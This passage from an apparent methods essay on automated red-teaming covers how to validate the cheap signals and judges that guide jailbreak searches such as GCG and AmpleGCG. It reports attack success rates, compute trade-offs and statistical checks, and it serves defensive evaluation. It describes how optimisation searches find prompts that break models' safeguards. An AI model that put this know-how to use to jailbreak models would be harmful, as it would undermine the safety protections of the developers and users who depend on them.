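| Similarity to a reference answer | With a good reference | Untested without a judge's help | On one of two models | Untested | No |
| A full judge's verdict | Usually | Yes | No | Finds more harm but overstates it | Accuracy varies |

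No signal has a clear yes in every column. HarmSig has the best record of any cheap signal used in a search. In *ECHO*, at least one of its top 25 choices succeeded for 75% to 89% of requests, depending on which of five open models was attacked. But nobody has tested whether equal HarmSig scores mean equal harm across attacks, or how HarmSig behaves in a much longer search.

The first column is the easiest to fill in because it takes only a fixed set of labelled responses. A good result there is weak evidence, since extra heartbeats also predicted death before CAST, but some signals fail even this check. *Safer Content or Firmer Refusals?* (2026) describes a harm score that counts words such as "illegal" and "harm". A refusal that calls the request harmful and illegal scores 30, while a dangerous answer that uses none of the listed words scores 0, so the score can fall after a successful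 attack.

The fourth column is hard to fill in because a search can reach the limit of what it can optimize before its signal fails. Akar set increasingly strong targets for pushing a model's activations away from refusal, and harmful responses became rarer once the target passed a moderate strength. But the strings the search found also matched the stronger targets less well, so the drop in harmful responses may be due as much to the search as to the signal.

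Even a judge can be less reliable on some target models than on others. *Jailbreaks Are Global or Regional?* (2026) rechecked 10% of a judge's verdicts on 12 models. Agreement was lowest on the models that attacks broke most often, and the judge's confidence was a poor indicator of this. Those models were also small and wrote more unclear replies, so the cause is uncertain.

### Is it enough to judge the final candidates?

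A proxy arguably needs no validation if a reliable judge checks every final candidate. The proxy then only has to raise the share of successful candidates in the pool, and its mistakes waste compute but don't end up in the results. Liao and Sun's first experiment supports this view. The likelihood of an opening was a poor guide to which candidate would succeed, but judging every candidate raised the share of solved requests from 20% to 77%.

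The opposing view is that final judging removes false successes but can't recover working prompts that the search never generated. On Liao and Sun's harder test set, GCG searched separately for each of 100 requests, taking 122 hours in total. Judging all of its roughly 192,000 candidates per request found working prompts for only 16 requests. AmpleGCG, a language model that Liao and Sun trained on strings that had worked for other requests, succeeded on 99 of the 100 with 200 candidates each, in about six minutes. Working prompts apparently existed for nearly every request, but for most requests GCG's candidates included none.

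The comparison is biased against GCG, because Liao and Sun chose over half of these requests from ones where GCG had already failed. AmpleGCG was also trained on strings that passed the same two automated checks, so some of its successes may exploit errors in those checks. The signal was not the only cause of the gap, since GCG found working prompts with the same kind of signal when it used it differently. When GCG minimised the average loss over 25 other requests, 257 saved candidates together succeeded on 94 of the 100.

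The two views concern different jobs that a score can do.

| Job of the score | What final judging corrects | What it leaves uncorrected |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the next step | Nothing | Good prompts that the program dropped, and everything they might have led to |
| Selecting the final candidate | A bad top choice, if the judge sees a shortlist | Real successes that missed the shortlist |
| Deciding when to stop | A false success in the results | The steps the search never took, unless it resumes |
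| Reporting the result | The proxy's false successes | The judge's own errors |

The argument for skipping validation holds for reporting, and for selection if the shortlist is long enough, but not when the signal steers the search or determines when it stops. Final judging may be enough for a developer who wants some real failures to fix. It isn't enough for one who treats a low success rate as evidence of safety, because it can't establish that the search covered the right places.

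A proxy can fail even to enrich the pool. Picking prompts by the intent score that Luo and colleagues tested was worse than picking at random. A tester should therefore check for enrichment even when a judge will read every final response.

### Lessons from online experiments

Technology companies have a similar problem and far more data than most hospitals. In an A/B test, a company randomly shows each user one of two versions of a product and compares the results. The outcome it most wants to improve, such as long-term growth, is called the north star metric. This metric often moves too slowly or too little for one experiment to detect, so companies also watch proxy metrics.

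Companies log the results of many experiments, so they can check a proxy against past results. *Choosing a Proxy Metric from Past Experiments* (2023) uses such records to find the best weighted combination of several proxies. A red team could likewise record the difference in each signal and the difference in judged harm for every pair of attacks it compares. It could then learn the weights for a combined score instead of guessing them.

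*Powerful A/B-Testing Metrics and Where to Find Them* (2024) uses past experiments to count three kinds of error. A proxy can move when the north star metric hasn't, stay still when it has, or move in the opposite direction. The third kind is worth counting separately in red-teaming, because it makes a program discard the attacks that work best.

A proxy that responds readily can look better than it is. *Pareto optimal proxy metrics* (2023) reports that the more sensitive a proxy is in the short term, the less well it detects changes in the long-term north star metric. Refusal matching behaved similarly when Cakar and colleagues searched for strings that suppress the refusal direction. Non-refusals became far more common, but the harm rate measured with HarmBench never exceeded 4%.

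Chou (2026), in *Blending Proxy Metrics with a North Star*, asks which metric to trust when both are available. The method, which Netflix has used, gives the north star more weight as the experiment gains statistical power and less as the proxy gets better. The usual way to combine two independent estimates, weighting each by the inverse of its squared error, shows why. Suppose a signal predicts the difference in harm between two prompts with a typical error of 6 percentage points. A judge has also labeled 4 of 20 responses harmful for one prompt and 2 of 20 for the other, a difference of 10 points with a standard error of about 11. The judged difference then gets only 22% of the weight. With 500 responses per prompt and the same harm rates, its standard error falls to about 2 points and its weight rises to 88%.

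Chou also concludes that experimenters with better proxies should run more, smaller experiments. In red-teaming, that would mean trying many prompts with few judged responses each. This applies only while the error stays at 6 points, and search pressure may increase it.

### A checking procedure

A tester can check a signal in five steps:

1. Write down what counts as harmful, choose a judge that fits this criterion, and check the judge against people.
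2. Run the search with the signal and again with random scores, on the same requests and with the same amount of compute. Judge equal-sized random samples of everything each search generated, as well as the final candidates.
3. Have people label random samples of high-scoring and low-scoring responses, from both early and late in the search.
4. Set aside whole types of attack and whole target models. Tune the signal and its threshold on the rest, then test them on what was set aside.
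5. Repeat the labelling each time the search becomes much longer, for example at 100, 1,000 and 10,000 candidates.

For the first step, *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* compared six judges on two human-labelled datasets. JADES did best overall, and HarmBench and StrongREJECT also did well. But a judge that does well on average can still miss many successes on one kind of request. In Wan and colleagues' comparison, the HarmBench classifier missed 16 of Llama 3's 26 labelled successes, and 14 of those 16 were responses to requests for misinformation, such as fake news. The human labels should therefore cover every kind of request that the search will use.

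*AI Security Leaderboard* gives a useful model for this check. Its researchers sampled responses at random within groups, labelled them, and then relabelled every case where the judge and the human had disagreed, without seeing the earlier labels. But relabelling only the disagreements can raise the measured agreement and never lower it, because nobody rechecks the cases where the judge and the human agreed but may both have been wrong. Relabelling some of the agreements too would remove this bias.

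The random control in the second step has to use the same amount of compute as the guided search, rather than the same number of steps. In their study of repeated sampling, Beyer and colleagues calculated that one step of GCG takes as much compute as sampling about 92 more responses, and one step of AutoDAN as much as about 322. Moving compute from optimisation to sampling raised success rates by up to 37 percentage points with the same total compute. Most of the five attacks improved little on their first prompt, so much of their apparent progress probably came from more tries.

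In the third step, the number of labels matters more than the share of replies labelled. *Jailbreaks Are Global or Regional?* recommends that people check at least 10% of replies, sampled across models and levels of judge confidence. Sampling this way is sensible, but 10% of 800 replies is only 80 labels, while 10% of a million is 100,000, far more than most teams can afford or need.

The fourth step is stricter than setting aside random responses, which leaves examples of every attack and every model in the tuning data. A random split therefore won't reveal whether a signal works only on the attacks used to tune it. Variants of one base model should stay on the same side of the split, since tuning a signal on one variant partly tunes it to the others.

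In the fifth step, the tester looks for the point where the signal keeps rising but harm in the labelled sample doesn't. Beyond that point, the program should stop, switch to a different signal or retrain its scorer on newly labelled responses.

#### Combining a few human labels with many automatic ones

People can't label every response, and judges make systematic mistakes. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) points out that a small set of human labels gives a noisy estimate, while a large set of judge labels gives a biased one. Prediction-powered inference combines them. It takes the judge's average over all N responses and corrects it by the average difference between human and judge on the n responses that have both labels:

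$$\hat h = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} J_i + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}(Y_j - J_j)$$

Here J is 1 if the judge calls a response harmful, and Y is 1 if a person does. Suppose a judge flags 12% of 10,000 responses. People label a random 500, of which the judge flagged 60. They reject 20 of those flags and find 5 harmful responses that the judge missed, so they count 45 harmful responses in all. The judge's rate is therefore 3 percentage points too high, and the corrected rate is 9%.

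Combining the judge's verdicts with the 500 human labels gives an estimate with a standard error of about 1.0 point, compared with 1.3 points for the human labels alone. Adding the verdicts reduces the error about as much as adding 250 human labels would. A better judge would reduce it further, but a very poor one would make the estimate noisier than the human labels alone. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) describes a variant called PPI++ that limits this risk by adjusting how much the judge's verdicts count.

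According to the same paper, most work using these methods assumes a sampling plan that doesn't depend on earlier results. A search that selects what to label as it goes breaks this assumption. The simplest solution is to save every response and draw the labelled sample at random after the run ends. The estimate then holds for that run, though not necessarily for the next one.

### A worked example

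A search has generated 10,000 candidates, and its signal passes 500 of them. People label a random 250 of the passes and find 50 harmful. They also label a random 250 of the 9,500 rejects and find 2 harmful. Scaling each sample up to the size of its group gives

$$\text{harmful passes} = 500\times\frac{50}{250} = 100 \qquad \text{harmful rejects} = 9{,}500\times\frac{2}{250} = 76$$

$$\text{precision} = \frac{100}{500} = 20\% \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{100}{100+76} \approx 57\%$$

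*Approximate Recall Confidence Intervals* (Webber, 2012) sets out the same calculation for document searches, such as legal searches where lawyers need to know how much relevant material they have missed.

Without the scaling, recall would appear to be 96%, because 50 of the 52 harmful responses in the labelled sample were passes. That figure is too high because each labelled reject represents 38 candidates and each labelled pass represents only 2. Medical researchers call this problem verification bias. Doctors often give the definitive test only to patients who screen positive, and *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* explains that this makes the screening test seem to miss fewer cases than it does. A red team that reads only the responses its signal passed has the same problem and can't estimate recall.

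The recall estimate depends heavily on the two harmful rejects.

| Harmful responses among 250 labelled rejects | Estimated harmful rejects | Estimated recall |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 100% |
| 1 | 38 | 72% |
| 2 | 76 | 57% |
| 3 | 114 | 47% |
| 4 | 152 | 40% |

A single label can move the result by 10 to 15 points near the observed value. Cronin and Vickers (2008), in *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*, found the same instability in an example with 500 patients, where finding one missed cancer instead of two raised the corrected recall from 77% to 87%.

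Finding 2 harmful responses in a sample of 250 gives a 95% interval of about 0.1% to 2.9% for the harmful rate. Across all 9,500 rejects, that is between 9 and 272 missed successes, which puts recall between 27% and 92% even if the figure of 100 harmful passes is exact. The method Webber recommends gives a recall interval of roughly 30% to 85%, which is still very wide. Precision is much better known, at about 16% to 24%, because people have labelled half of the passes.

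Even if none of the 250 labeled rejects had been harmful, recall could have been as low as 42%, because that result is consistent with up to 139 missed successes. Webber notes that anyone who reports only the single best estimate has an incentive to label fewer rejects, since a smaller sample is less likely to contain a harmful one.

Labelling ten times as many rejects would narrow the recall estimate a lot. If 20 of 2,500 were harmful, recall would be between about 46% and 68%. Five human ratings for each of the 2,500 responses would cost about $4,600 at the price given earlier.

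A cheaper plan is to have a judge score all the rejects and have people label a larger share of those it flags than of the rest. Webber shows that dividing a sample this way improves the estimate when harm is much more common in one part than in the other. But the unflagged rejects still need a large sample. If people labeled 250 and found none harmful, up to 1.5% of all the unflagged rejects could still be harmful, which would be well over 100 candidates.

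The tester should also compare early and late passes. Suppose the 250 labelled passes were split evenly between the early and late parts of the search, and 37 of the early ones were harmful but only 13 of the late ones. Precision would have fallen from 30% to 10%, a drop about four times its standard error, even though the overall figure was still 20%. Continuing the search would mean relying on a signal that was getting worse.

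About 1.8% of all the candidates are harmful, compared with 20% of those that pass, so the signal enriches the pool about 11-fold. Allowing for the uncertainty about the rejects, the enrichment is between 5-fold and 18-fold. That justifies using the signal to make a shortlist, but not steering the search by it without a second check, because the program may be dropping anywhere from a quarter to nearly three-quarters of its working prompts. Recall also covers only the 10,000 candidates that the search generated, so the random control is needed to show whether another search would have reached more.

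### What to report

Medical journals have a checklist for reporting randomised trials, called CONSORT. Manyara, Davies and colleagues (2024), in *Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial reports (CONSORT-Surrogate)*, extended it to trials whose main outcome is a surrogate, after surveying nearly 200 researchers, regulators, patients and others. They cite an analysis in which only 37 of 109 reports on such trials discussed whether the surrogate was valid. Red-teaming papers often don't even define harmfulness. Of the 76 that Wan and colleagues reviewed, 23 gave no definition and only 5 developed their own.

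Most of the CONSORT-Surrogate items have a direct equivalent in red-teaming.

| Item | What trial authors should report | What red-teamers could report |
|---|---|---|
| 1b.1, 2.1 | That the main outcome is a surrogate, and what it stands for | Which score did each of the four jobs, and the criterion for harm |
| 6a.1 | Why they used a surrogate | Whether the reason was cost, speed or limited access to the model |
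| 6a.2 | Evidence that it is valid, and valid in this setting | The attacks, target models and search lengths on which people checked it, with "untested" for the rest |
| 7a.1 | Whether the sample size reflects the smallest surrogate effect that predicts a benefit | The smallest rise in the signal that predicts more harm, and the number of requests and tries |
| 17a.1 | The effect on every part of a combined outcome | Each term of a combined score separately |
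| 22.1 | What the results mean, given how valid the surrogate is | Precision, recall and a corrected success rate, with intervals |
| 22.2 | Whether the trial could detect the treatment's harms | The kinds of failure that the search could have missed |
| 22.3 | Plans to verify the result on the true outcome | Plans for labelling more responses |
| 26.1 | Whether participants knew that the trial used a surrogate | Whether the people deciding on a model's release know that the result rests on a proxy |
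| 26.2 | How other researchers can get the data | How they can get the saved responses, scores and labels, with limits on dangerous material |

Item 26.1 needs the most adaptation because a red-teaming search has no patients. Trial researchers also seem to neglect it, since Manyara and colleagues found no published report that followed it well enough to use as an example.

The checklist doesn't specify which methods provide good enough evidence of validity, and authors can comply by stating that they have no evidence. Even that statement would help in red-teaming, because readers could then tell an untested signal from a tested one.

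Red-teaming also needs some items that trials don't. Wan and colleagues recommend reporting the judge's instructions, its exact model version, the cut-off for success and any relevant expertise the human labellers have. They also suggest using more than one judge when comparing attacks or models. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* adds that every method in a comparison should get the same number of responses. Even then, the number chosen can change the result. When Beyer and colleagues attacked two models with GCG, Gemma 3 1B looked safer than Llama 3.1 8B with one response per request but less safe with 50.
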